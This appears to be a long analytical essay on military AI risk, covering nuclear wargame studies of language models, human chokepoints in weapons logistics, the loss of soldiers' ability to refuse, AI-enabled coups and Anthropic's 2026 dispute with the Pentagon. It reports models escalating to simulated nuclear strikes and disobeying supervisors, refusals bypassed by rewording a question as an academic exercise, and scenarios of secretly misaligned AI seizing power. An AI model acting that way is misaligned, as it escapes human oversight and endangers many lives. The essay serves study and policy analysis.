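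That calculation helps to reconcile Payne's results with the much less alarming ones of Jensen and colleagues, whose study came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Each question was separate, and the models had no game to win. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

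Their most useful finding for anyone planning to put a model on a headquarters staff is that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because some of it may reflect real differences in strategy.

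A model's advice on whether to launch a nuclear strike can depend on the language it is asked in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival with no risk of retaliation. In a version where the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs, although the instructions did not. Five other models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. Launching was always the winning move, so these rates reveal little about real crises, but the gap between languages suggests that testing a model only in English may miss how it behaves in other languages.

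### Comparing models with people

None of these nuclear experiments included human players, so they can't show whether the models were more or less aggressive than people would have been. The best comparison comes from a game with no nuclear options, about a crisis near Taiwan. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play it in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models play it by simulating whole teams.

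Across 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. In the first part of the game, every model was more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but two were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for targeting. The simulated discussions were more worrying. The imaginary team members hardly ever argued, so a president who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would hear very little disagreement. Describing the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

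Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They are right, and the point applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones. They also offer a plausible reason for the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would absorb this slant.

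Role-play is also limited because a model may respond to it as a game rather than as a real decision. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice appeared as a move in an academic exercise. A high launch rate in the exercise therefore doesn't show that a model would recommend a launch to a real commander. Refusals also offer little protection if a user can get around them by rewording the question.

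These experiments can expose faults before anyone relies on a model. If its advice changes when someone repeats the question, adds a deadline or switches language, a staff officer should not treat any single answer as considered advice, and it takes no human baseline to conclude this. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that simulations could also help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where it can be contained. They would be more useful for finding possibilities that planners had overlooked than for estimating how likely each one is.

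### Singer's objection

Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, argued in June 2026 that the attention to AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from the real danger, which is human decisions. His case against the launch scenario is strong. Political leaders usually trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers found none for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

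Singer is less convincing when he argues that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. A leader's judgement depends on staff reports, which AI may have produced. When a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo during the war with Iran, people still made every decision, and nobody had to overrule their own judgement to get it wrong. Perimeter also weakens his claim that leaders would never consider handing over launch decisions. Soviet leaders kept people in the system, but they came much closer to automatic retaliation than we would expect from his account of political incentives.

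Singer's objection does not address the indirect route, and much of his essay supports it. He thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely by fuelling an arms race, spreading false or misleading information, and helping new weapons shorten the time for decisions. He also expects opposing military AI systems to meet for the first time in a live crisis, where he considers miscalculation almost certain. A failure in a conventional network could lead to nuclear war through false or misleading information, shorter decision times or miscalculation, even if a human makes the final choice.

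The disagreement is mostly about remedies. Singer dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as largely symbolic and would rather limit hypersonic missiles. But a rule against automatic launch has few drawbacks and would prevent a modern Perimeter. It needs to be combined with protections earlier in the process. Armies could mark sites that serve an enemy's nuclear forces and require separate approval before attacking them. They could also keep at least one source of nuclear warning out of the data that conventional networks share.

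The indirect route still requires several human failures in a row. Leaders would have to get into a war with another nuclear power, misread an attack or an alarm, decide to launch, and then fail to stop before dozens of warheads had exploded. People have avoided that outcome in every crisis and false alarm since 1945. This is good evidence that leaders fear nuclear war and look for reasons not to start one. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in a large conventional war between nuclear powers, because there has never been one. A failure of these networks would be most dangerous in such a war.

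## Which steps still depend on people, and would that stop a failure?

Sceptics reply to most of these scenarios that weapons run out. People have to build each missile, drive it to the base, attach it to the aircraft and fill the tank. If they lose control of the software, they can stop doing these jobs, and the network will soon have nothing left to fire. Each job is a chokepoint, a step that needs people and where they could stop the whole process. Dubber and Lazar, who fear rogue software far more than rogue hardware, add that even the most powerful weapons can have physical controls and human overrides.

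Sceptics also argue that armies won't give machines control, that AI makes human judgement more necessary, that ordinary engineering can keep faults small, and that military systems are too poorly connected for a fault to spread far.

### What a weapons network needs from people

People can intervene most quickly by cutting communications. Switching off a transmitter cuts off a remotely piloted aircraft in seconds. The need for a link also limits which AI systems could direct a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links. A model that runs only on distant servers therefore can't power one. If such a model took over a headquarters, it would lose its influence over a drone as soon as the link broke.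 But a drone that was already choosing its own targets would continue using its simpler onboard software, and nobody could recall it.

Technicians can turn off a server at once if they know which one is at fault, but cutting the outside power supply to a military base may have no effect for days because important sites keep generators. Since 2017, US Army policy has required bases to be able to supply their critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days.

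Transport and production take longer still. A thousand standard 155-millimetre artillery shells weigh about 45 tonnes, and people have to load, drive and unload the lorries that carry them. A cruise missile commonly takes around two years from order to delivery. If every worker at the factory walked out, the army would still have the missiles it already owned.

### A Reaper and a small drone through a day

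The MQ-9 Reaper is a large American drone that can carry eight Hellfire missiles. Before a flight, mechanics inspect it and pump in up to 1,800 kilograms of fuel. A loading crew, usually of three, attaches the missiles and pulls out the safety pins. A pilot and a sensor operator, who may be on another continent, then fly the aircraft by satellite. It can stay up for about 27 hours with a light load, or about 14 with a full set of weapons.

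Flying one aircraft around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes six people, but the US Air Force estimated in 2011 that it needed at least 168 in total to keep a single Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours. Many of them studied the video. Software can now do part of that work, so the number today could be much lower, but the mechanics and loaders are harder to replace.

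Suppose everyone stopped work. A real Reaper that loses its link follows a programmed route and does not fire. A hypothetical version that chose its own targets could fly for eight more hours and fire eight missiles. It could land automatically, as newer Reapers can, but would then need people to refuel and rearm it. If 200 fully armed Reapers of this kind were in the air at once, far more than the Air Force normally flies, they would carry 1,600 missiles and, at ten deaths per missile, would kill 16,000 people before running out.

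A small attack drone of the kind common in Ukraine has a much shorter working life. One member of its team flies it, another fits the battery and the explosive, and a third may watch the map. With a warhead of a kilogram or two, it can fly for perhaps 15 minutes. It doesn't come back, so the team has to unpack another drone for the next attack, which takes a few minutes. A team that launches two an hour for ten hours uses up 20 drones. If the team walks away, the drone already in the air will be finished within about 15 minutes.

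These teams depend on a large supply effort. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on the human side of uncrewed warfare, cites a RUSI estimate that Ukraine lost about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. It argues that replacing soldiers with machines puts more strain on factories and supply lines that are already struggling. This supports the sceptics, because a force that uses up its weapons this quickly can't fight for long without workers and drivers.

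However, drones can also be prepared in advance and stored until they are needed. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, it used 117 drones hidden in lorries with roofs that opened by remote control. Pilots flew the drones from far away, but nobody had to arm or charge them that day because people had already done so. The operation depended on lorry drivers for the whole journey, but they reportedly did not know what they were carrying, so they had no reason to refuse. Relying on people at a particular step can stop a failure only if those people know what they are being asked to do.

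### How far have armies automated supply and repair?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expected logistics and administration to be the military tasks most likely to become fully automatic, because the data are plentiful and the goals are clear. They are among the best-known sceptics of automated warfare, so their prediction is a problem for anyone who relies on supply staff as a safeguard.

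As of 2026, the prediction has come true mainly for planning and paperwork. Software can forecast when a part will wear out, order a replacement and choose a route for the lorry, but a mechanic still has to fit the part. Congress's auditors found in 2022 that the American military services had made limited progress even in forecasting repairs, although Pentagon policy had called for this for about two decades.

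Automation of the physical work is patchier. In 2021 a prototype of the US Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel a fighter in flight. Ground robots in Ukraine carry ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back. The USX-1 Defiant, an experimental American ship launched in 2025, has no room for a crew. But people still have to fill the tanker, load the robots and service the ship in port. No armed force has publicly shown a combat unit that can arm, fuel, launch, recover and repair its own aircraft without people.

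Forecasts of robot armies have tended to be premature. *Ghost in the Machine* cites a 2017 prediction by John Bassett, a British intelligence analyst, that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the military had 1.28 million people on active duty, and Replicator, its best-known drone programme, had a target of tens of thousands of drones.

Longer endurance could weaken the physical checks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers uncrewed bombers that refuel in the air and stay up for weeks or months, and uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for years. These machines would go much longer without a mechanic, but a submarine could still fire only the torpedoes it left with.

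General-purpose robots could matter more, because they might eventually do the loading and repairs. RAND, an American research institute, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from giving hostile AI systems bodies. It also thinks existing good practice for such machines could reduce the danger if people applied it properly. Finding a fuel leak on an airfield in the rain is also much harder for a robot than moving boxes around a warehouse.

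Automating paperwork may already weaken human checks, even though people still do the physical work. Mechanics and drivers act on work orders. If the software that writes these orders is faulty or an intruder has altered it, mechanics may arm the wrong aircraft and drivers may deliver missiles to the wrong unit, even when they follow their orders correctly.

### What an AI would need to outlast people

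RAND researchers asked in 2025 what it would take for AI to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team concluded that an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

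The last requirement would be very hard to meet, for the same reasons that a Reaper can't operate for two days on its own. The team also found that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

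But most of these obstacles don't apply to an event that kills ten million people. A nuclear war could kill that many in a day, even if no AI had that goal, and nobody would need to repair the launchers afterwards. Software inside a military network also wouldn't have to persuade people to help it, because maintaining the network is already their job. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's finding that AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it enough access and the power to make decisions.

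People could also no longer rely on cutting off power or water to stop the network if the same AI controlled those supplies. RAND has considered a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run critical infrastructure. People might then have to stop the AI while their own supplies were failing. No weapons network today has close to this much control.

### Do commanders want weapons they can't control?

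Horowitz doubts that armies will let things get that far. "Militaries want their systems to work", he writes, and a weapon with serious safety flaws doesn't work well. Soldiers whose lives depend on a weapon have good reason to test it. Political leaders also want to keep their options open in a crisis and decide for themselves whether a conflict grows. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led America's bomber and missile forces, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew, and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly on an aircraft that would carry nuclear weapons.

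Autonomous weapons could kill soldiers on their own side much faster than people could intervene. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that this gives armies another reason to keep people in the chain of decisions as a fail-safe.

All this makes it unlikely that an officer would knowingly launch a swarm that might attack its own side. Horowitz told Schneider that he was not very worried about a rogue swarm in the American armed forces, partly because someone accountable for the result would still have to activate it. He was more worried that senior leaders who know little about AI would put too much trust in tools such as Maven. Procedures and training restrain soldiers in the field, but they don't necessarily apply to those leaders.

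Horowitz's theory of how trust in a technology changes also shows how an army that wants control could lose it. During an early period of hype, people believe the technology works better than it does, so they check for errors less often. As it improves, they may come to trust it too little. Armies should aim for what he calls calibration, where trust matches performance. A general who wants reliable weapons could still connect an unreliable program to a missile battery during the hype, wrongly believing that it is reliable.

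The incentive is weaker when a mistake hurts somebody else, as at Minab. The database error that probably caused the strike had gone uncorrected for years without consequences for any American commander.

Fear can also make governments less cautious. Horowitz expects governments to take more risks with AI when they are less confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. He thinks officers who are wary of AI may clash with governments that want it adopted faster. Hegseth's January strategy, which lists testing among the obstacles to remove, suggests that this conflict has already begun in Washington.

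The argument from incentives is strongest against a takeover, because no commander wants weapons that obey someone else. Leaders also have a reason to limit automatic retaliation, but each side may still automate its defences for fear of being too slow. The argument is weakest against empty approval, because a commander can sincerely want control and believe that an approval button provides it.

### More demand for judgement, but not more supply

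Goldfarb and Lindsay offer a different reason to expect people to stay involved. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the launcher justifies the danger to people in a clinic beside it. AI has made prediction easier, which should increase demand for judgement, just as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter.

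Their 2020 essay sorts military tasks by how good the data are and how clear the goals are. They expect machines to take over supply work, which has good data and clear goals. Strategy and command score badly on both and should stay with people. Intelligence analysis has plenty of data but calls for difficult judgements, so people and machines do best together. Targeting errors appear in tasks with clear goals but poor data. An army may be tempted to automate such a task because it is easy to specify, and then find that the machine often gets it wrong.

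*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war, because war tends to produce poor data and hard judgements. This is a convincing account of what a good army needs, but it is less informative about what armies will do. A headquarters that receives ten times as many possible targets with the same staff has less judgement available for each. Human judgement would then be more valuable, but also so scarce that approvals may become a formality.

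Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that one human judgement can cover many cases if a commander can specify in advance what should happen in each situation. If the reports about Lavender are right, the choice of the score at which someone counted as a militant covered thousands of people. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most combat to be too messy for such rules to work well, but a commander in a hurry may use them anyway.

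The line between prediction and judgement has blurred since they wrote in 2020, when they were thinking of programs that classify images or forecast outcomes. Language models now draft plans and can rank targets by importance. Such a ranking answers a question about values, even if the model doesn't understand why the answer matters, and a tired officer can accept it as easily as a program's identification of a truck.

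Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that an enemy will use disinformation, tampered data and moral controversy to attack the human judgement that an AI-equipped force relies on. The people who serve as a safeguard in a network are therefore also targets. In runaway escalation, their judgement helps only if they used it beforehand to set the limits.

### Audits, fail-safes and circuit breakers

When a person can't check everything a system does, engineers have other ways to control it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe many of them in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think that requiring human review of every action usually turns the reviewer into a rubber stamp or lets a less safe competitor win. They prefer to audit a system before use, monitor it while it runs, and build in fail-safes that put it into a safe state when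 something breaks. Circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set limit, and engineers can also restrict its access and make its actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to introduce AI gradually, because a system has to perform well on small tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

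"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly excludes military AI from its analysis, and several of the pressures for safety it relies on are weaker in war. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence after safety problems, but armies don't operate under a regulator's licence. The paper argues that accidents with civilian AI mostly hurt the country that adopts it, as accidents at nuclear power stations do, so governments have good reason to be careful. Targeting errors, however, often hurt people in another country. Air strikes also can't be undone, unlike an office mistake such as deleting a file.

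Civilian institutions don't always wait for proof that a program works either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One reason was that it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, so it partly relied on someone having already spotted the illness. Testers of a targeting program could make a similar mistake if their data included signs that an analyst had already identified the target.

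Still, most of these methods would work in an army that chose to use them. If a missile battery locked after ten launches until an officer released it, the limit would slow an intruder as well as a runaway exchange. It could also help with empty approval if the officer had to look at what the first ten missiles hit before releasing more. But an army that wanted to strike faster could raise the limit to 1,000, so the safeguard would depend on who was allowed to change it.

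Gradual adoption offers no protection against an intruder. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They also argue for distributing defences widely rather than relying on a single chokepoint to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

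The same advice makes sense for weapons, but the defences have to be independent, for the same reason that an AI model is a poor check on its own work. In a linked network, the loader, the driver and the approving officer may all get their information about the war from the same source.

### Do bad connections contain a failure?

Sceptics can also point to the gaps between military systems, which stop some mistakes from spreading. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe how personnel at lower levels "struggle to connect systems", negotiate access to data and deal with configuration glitches.

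A simple model can be used to estimate how much poor connections limit the spread of a fault. Suppose each system sends data to *m* others, and a fault has a probability *q* of crossing each link. One faulty system then passes the fault directly to *mq* others on average. If *mq* is below 1, the fault dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *mq*) systems, including the first.

With four links per system and a 20 per cent chance of a fault crossing each link, a fault affects 5 systems on average. At 24 per cent, it affects 25. Above 25 per cent, it can keep spreading until it runs out of systems to reach. A modest improvement in connections can therefore remove most of the protection that poor connections provide. There may be little warning, because nearly every earlier fault would have stayed contained. Nobody has published the number of links per system or the chance of a fault crossing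 them for a real military network. Engineers can lower that chance by checking data at each link, which is a better safeguard than relying on poor connections.

Poor connections between systems mainly limit intruders, who have to break into more systems one by one, and bad data, which reaches fewer users. They do little to prevent empty approval, which needs only one officer and one unreliable source. They do least to prevent runaway escalation, because hostile networks aren't linked to begin with and affect each other through what their sensors detect, such as an incoming missile.

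### How much can happen before supplies stop?

If a force has *L* weapons loaded when a failure begins, and people load *R* more each day for *t* days, it can fire at most *L* + *Rt* weapons. The three forms of loss differ mostly in *t*, how long people keep reloading.

Suppose a force has 1,000 loaded missiles and its crews can reload 300 a day. A runaway exchange may be over before anyone reloads, so the force could fire 1,000. If an intruder or a misaligned AI took over and the crews noticed after a day, the force could fire 1,300. If human approval is an empty formality, nobody sees a reason to stop, and over 38 days, the length of the opening phase of the war on Iran, the crews would supply 12,400 missiles. Many of those could hit legitimate targets, but the crews would also supply the missiles for wrongful strikes.

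At ten deaths per missile, killing 10 million people would take a million missiles. This force would need about nine years to fire them, even if every one hit the wrong people. Because the force depends on human labour, a catastrophe through conventional missiles alone is very unlikely. A state that kept millions of small drones charged, armed and close to cities would have a much larger *L*, but no state is known to do this.

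Most of these limits don't apply to nuclear weapons because people have already prepared them for use. The United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes without refuelling or rearming, so a shortage of fuel, parts or drivers would come too late to stop an attack. Only the people who would have to order the attack and carry it out could still stop it.

The times in this table are rough and assume that people try to use each chokepoint. None of the steps limits empty approval, in which people sign off without really checking, unless someone at that step notices that something is wrong.

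| Chokepoint | How long it takes to bite | Form of loss it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Activation by a person | Immediately, before the first shot | Takeover; also runaway escalation if forces are not already on automatic |
| Communications | Seconds after someone cuts the link | Takeover from a distance, but not weapons already choosing their own targets |
| Power for servers | At once if someone switches them off; two weeks or more if only the outside supply fails | Takeover that relies on large AI models |
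| Fuel or batteries | About 15 minutes for a small drone; 14 to 27 hours for a Reaper | Takeover of drones and aircraft, but not missiles ready to launch |
| Arming and reloading | As soon as the loaded weapons are gone | Long takeover; limits runaway escalation to the first salvo |
| Repair | Days to weeks | Long takeover |
| Transport | Days to weeks, depending on local stocks | Long takeover |
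| Munitions production | Months to years | Only a very long takeover |

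## What is lost if soldiers and officials can no longer refuse?

A mechanic who stops loading missiles because the software has gone wrong is helping the army regain control of its network. But a mechanic may also stop because the missiles are meant for a crowd of protesters, defying leaders whose network is working as they intend. This second kind of refusal has long limited what governments can do to people, because large-scale violence used to require the cooperation of thousands, who sometimes withheld it.

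### Petrograd and Beijing

On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and killed dozens of people. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again. They killed their commander and went to neighbouring barracks to persuade other regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had mutinied, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

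In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June, his troops advanced under other officers, and the army shot its way into the city centre. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand.

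Xu far outranked the men who began the Petrograd mutiny, but his refusal changed little because China's leaders needed only one willing commander for his army and soon found one. The tsar needed a whole garrison and could not replace it. Refusal is therefore a strong check only when a government needs more willing people than it can find. Suppose one in 100 soldiers in an army of 100,000 would fire on peaceful protesters. With only 1,000 such soldiers, an operation that needs 10,000 would fail, but one that needs 50 drone operators would have 20 times as many candidates as it requires.

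Refusal often failed to stop coups even when armies consisted entirely of people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Refusal can also do harm, since a coup can begin when an officer ignores a lawful order from an elected government.

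### How a linked network could weaken refusal

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats today have to rely on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

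Surveillance also used to need many people. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Software that transcribes and sorts conversations could do much of their work. Amodei imagines a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations and finds pockets of disloyalty before they grow. A government could also use such a system on its own army. It could identify the officers most likely to refuse and move them elsewhere before giving the order, and find the 50 operators most likely to obey.

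The Stasi's history also shows the limits of surveillance alone. The Stasi knew a great deal about its opponents, but on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police and soldiers, and no commander gave the order to fire. Someone would still have to order machines to fire, but that person would no longer have to worry about troops refusing or changing sides.

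A linked network also divides responsibility among many people. One team collects the data, another sets the score at which someone counts as a threat, an official approves the list, and software sends the drones. Each person involved can believe that somebody else made the real decision.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s suggest that people are more likely to refuse when they must do the harm themselves and when they see others refuse. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only assisted, 37 of 40 did. When two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. Later researchers have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real,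 so the exact numbers are a poor guide to how soldiers behave. Still, the pattern fits Petrograd, where men who had themselves fired on a crowd decided together not to do it again. Automation would move people further from the harm and leave them with fewer colleagues whose refusal they might follow.

A drone army would still need mechanics, loaders and drivers, and they could also refuse. But they might not know that they had a reason to, because an aircraft sent to attack protesters needs the same fuel as one sent to the border.

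### What states have built so far

China has the best-documented large-scale system for combining surveillance data for policing. In Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police files, and flags people for investigation. Leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps that the government called training centres, and jailed another 706.

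In Xinjiang, software was used to select people for investigation, but police officers made the arrests, and enough of them obeyed orders to detain thousands of people in a week. This weakens the claim that a government needs automated force to repress people on a huge scale. Automated force would matter most to a government that could not count on its police.

The United States has begun to combine data for enforcement too. In 2025 its immigration police agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps them choose whom to deport. Palantir also builds Maven, but no public evidence connects ImmigrationOS to weapons.

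Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) reports that authorities in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory, among other places, have used drones to record and profile protesters. It treats police use of autonomous weapons as something to expect, but documents no case of it. The closest thing in use may be a pair of remote-controlled guns that the Israeli army set up in the West Bank in 2022, which fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target, but a soldier decides when to fire. There is no public evidence that any state has linked mass surveillance to machines that use force on its own population without a human decision.

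The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by Human Rights Watch, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely carried it out. This is plausible but hard to test, because people who stay at home out of fear are hard to distinguish from people who didn't want to protest. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil rights, wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly.

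### Could a machine refuse an unlawful order?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of America's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 as an act of disobedience. They ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for similar disobedience. They suggest that if the weapons are too dangerous to allow disobedience, perhaps nobody should build such systems.

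A machine that can disobey an unlawful order might also disobey an order not to attack. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 language models in which models disobeyed their supervisors' commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. An army would want a system that can refuse to begin a massacre but can never refuse an order to stop. Engineers can, for example, train the software to decline unlawful attacks and also give people a shut-off that does not depend on the software's judgement. Forethought recommends both measures. Even so, a missile defence that is able to refuse orders might wrongly decline to fire and let a missile through.

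Someone also has to decide whose orders robot soldiers should follow. Forethought describes a scenario in which a government hurries to buy them during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots follow some illegal orders, even though none of their makers was planning a coup.

Machines may also be easier to deceive than soldiers. A soldier in a square can see that the crowd is unarmed, whereas a drone may have only a label describing it as an armed mob. A thousand drones running the same model would also tend to make the same choice. If the model refuses, the whole force stops, which would be a stronger check than any human army provides. But if it agrees, there are no soldiers to change their minds the next morning, as those of the Volynsky Regiment did in 1917. A leader could also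 privately try different wordings of an order on a single copy until one worked, then send it to the rest. Testing orders on human officers this way would reveal the plan to each of them.

A different approach is to give people outside the chain of command the power to refuse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. He would also ban both the police and the military from using these weapons inside the country. An off switch would help only if the people commanding the weapons could not disconnect it, so its technical design would matter as much as the law that created it.

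### From one group's control to nobody's

A president who used a weapons network to seize power would still control it, but everyone else would have lost the ability to direct or stop it. This differs from a failure in which nobody can stop the network, and the remedies for the two can conflict. For example, giving the head of state sole command might make a weapon easier to stop in an emergency, but it would also make a coup easier.

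A small group that seized control could still lose it to the AI it relied on. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with secretly misaligned AI, and that the coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself. Forethought's researchers explained the connection in a discussion on LessWrong, *AI-enabled coups*. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with enormous power, but can't easily ask people to check what it is doing, because most people would oppose the plan. Keeping the plot secret would therefore also make it harder for the plotters to discover that the AI was misaligned.

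A good counterargument in the same discussion is that if an AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, that would suggest the AI was following instructions. Another participant replied that a misaligned AI might keep the new ruler in place for as long as a human leader was useful, for instance in dealing with other countries. The reply seems right to me, but it doesn't fully answer the counterargument.

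An AI that still needs a ruler has a reason to obey, whatever its aims are, so its obedience would be weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed the ruler.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this depended on much more capable AI than existed then. Models have improved greatly since, but the most alarming of these scenarios assume that an army has replaced its soldiers with machines, and no army has done so.

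People could also lose control without a coup, through what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In 1918, two years after introducing conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those who had turned 19 while serving in the war. If machines take over more of this work, governments will have less reason to listen, even though each replacement may look sensible by itself. Fujimoto and Benz apply this argument to armed forces. Commanders who compare people with faster and possibly cheaper machines will keep choosing the machines, until operations are too complex for anyone to oversee and even the leaders may have lost control.

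The historical side of this argument is only partly convincing. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both needed millions of soldiers and gave them very little say, while the United States ended conscription in 1973 and remained a democracy. A government's need for soldiers is one of several supports for political freedom. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that each country might do well to insist that its rivals keep people in charge of their weapons. Even an enemy's soldiers may show compassion that a system built only to achieve military objectives might lack.

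### Anthropic's refusal

The best-known refusal of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not oppose military AI. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, and Claude was part of Maven.

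In his January essay, Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies may need them for defence, and he asks for great caution and proper safeguards before anyone relies on them.

The government refused to accept any restrictions. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier could not set the limits. The talks collapsed in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

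Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October the company asked all the court's judges to reconsider, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In mid-November the ruling still stood.

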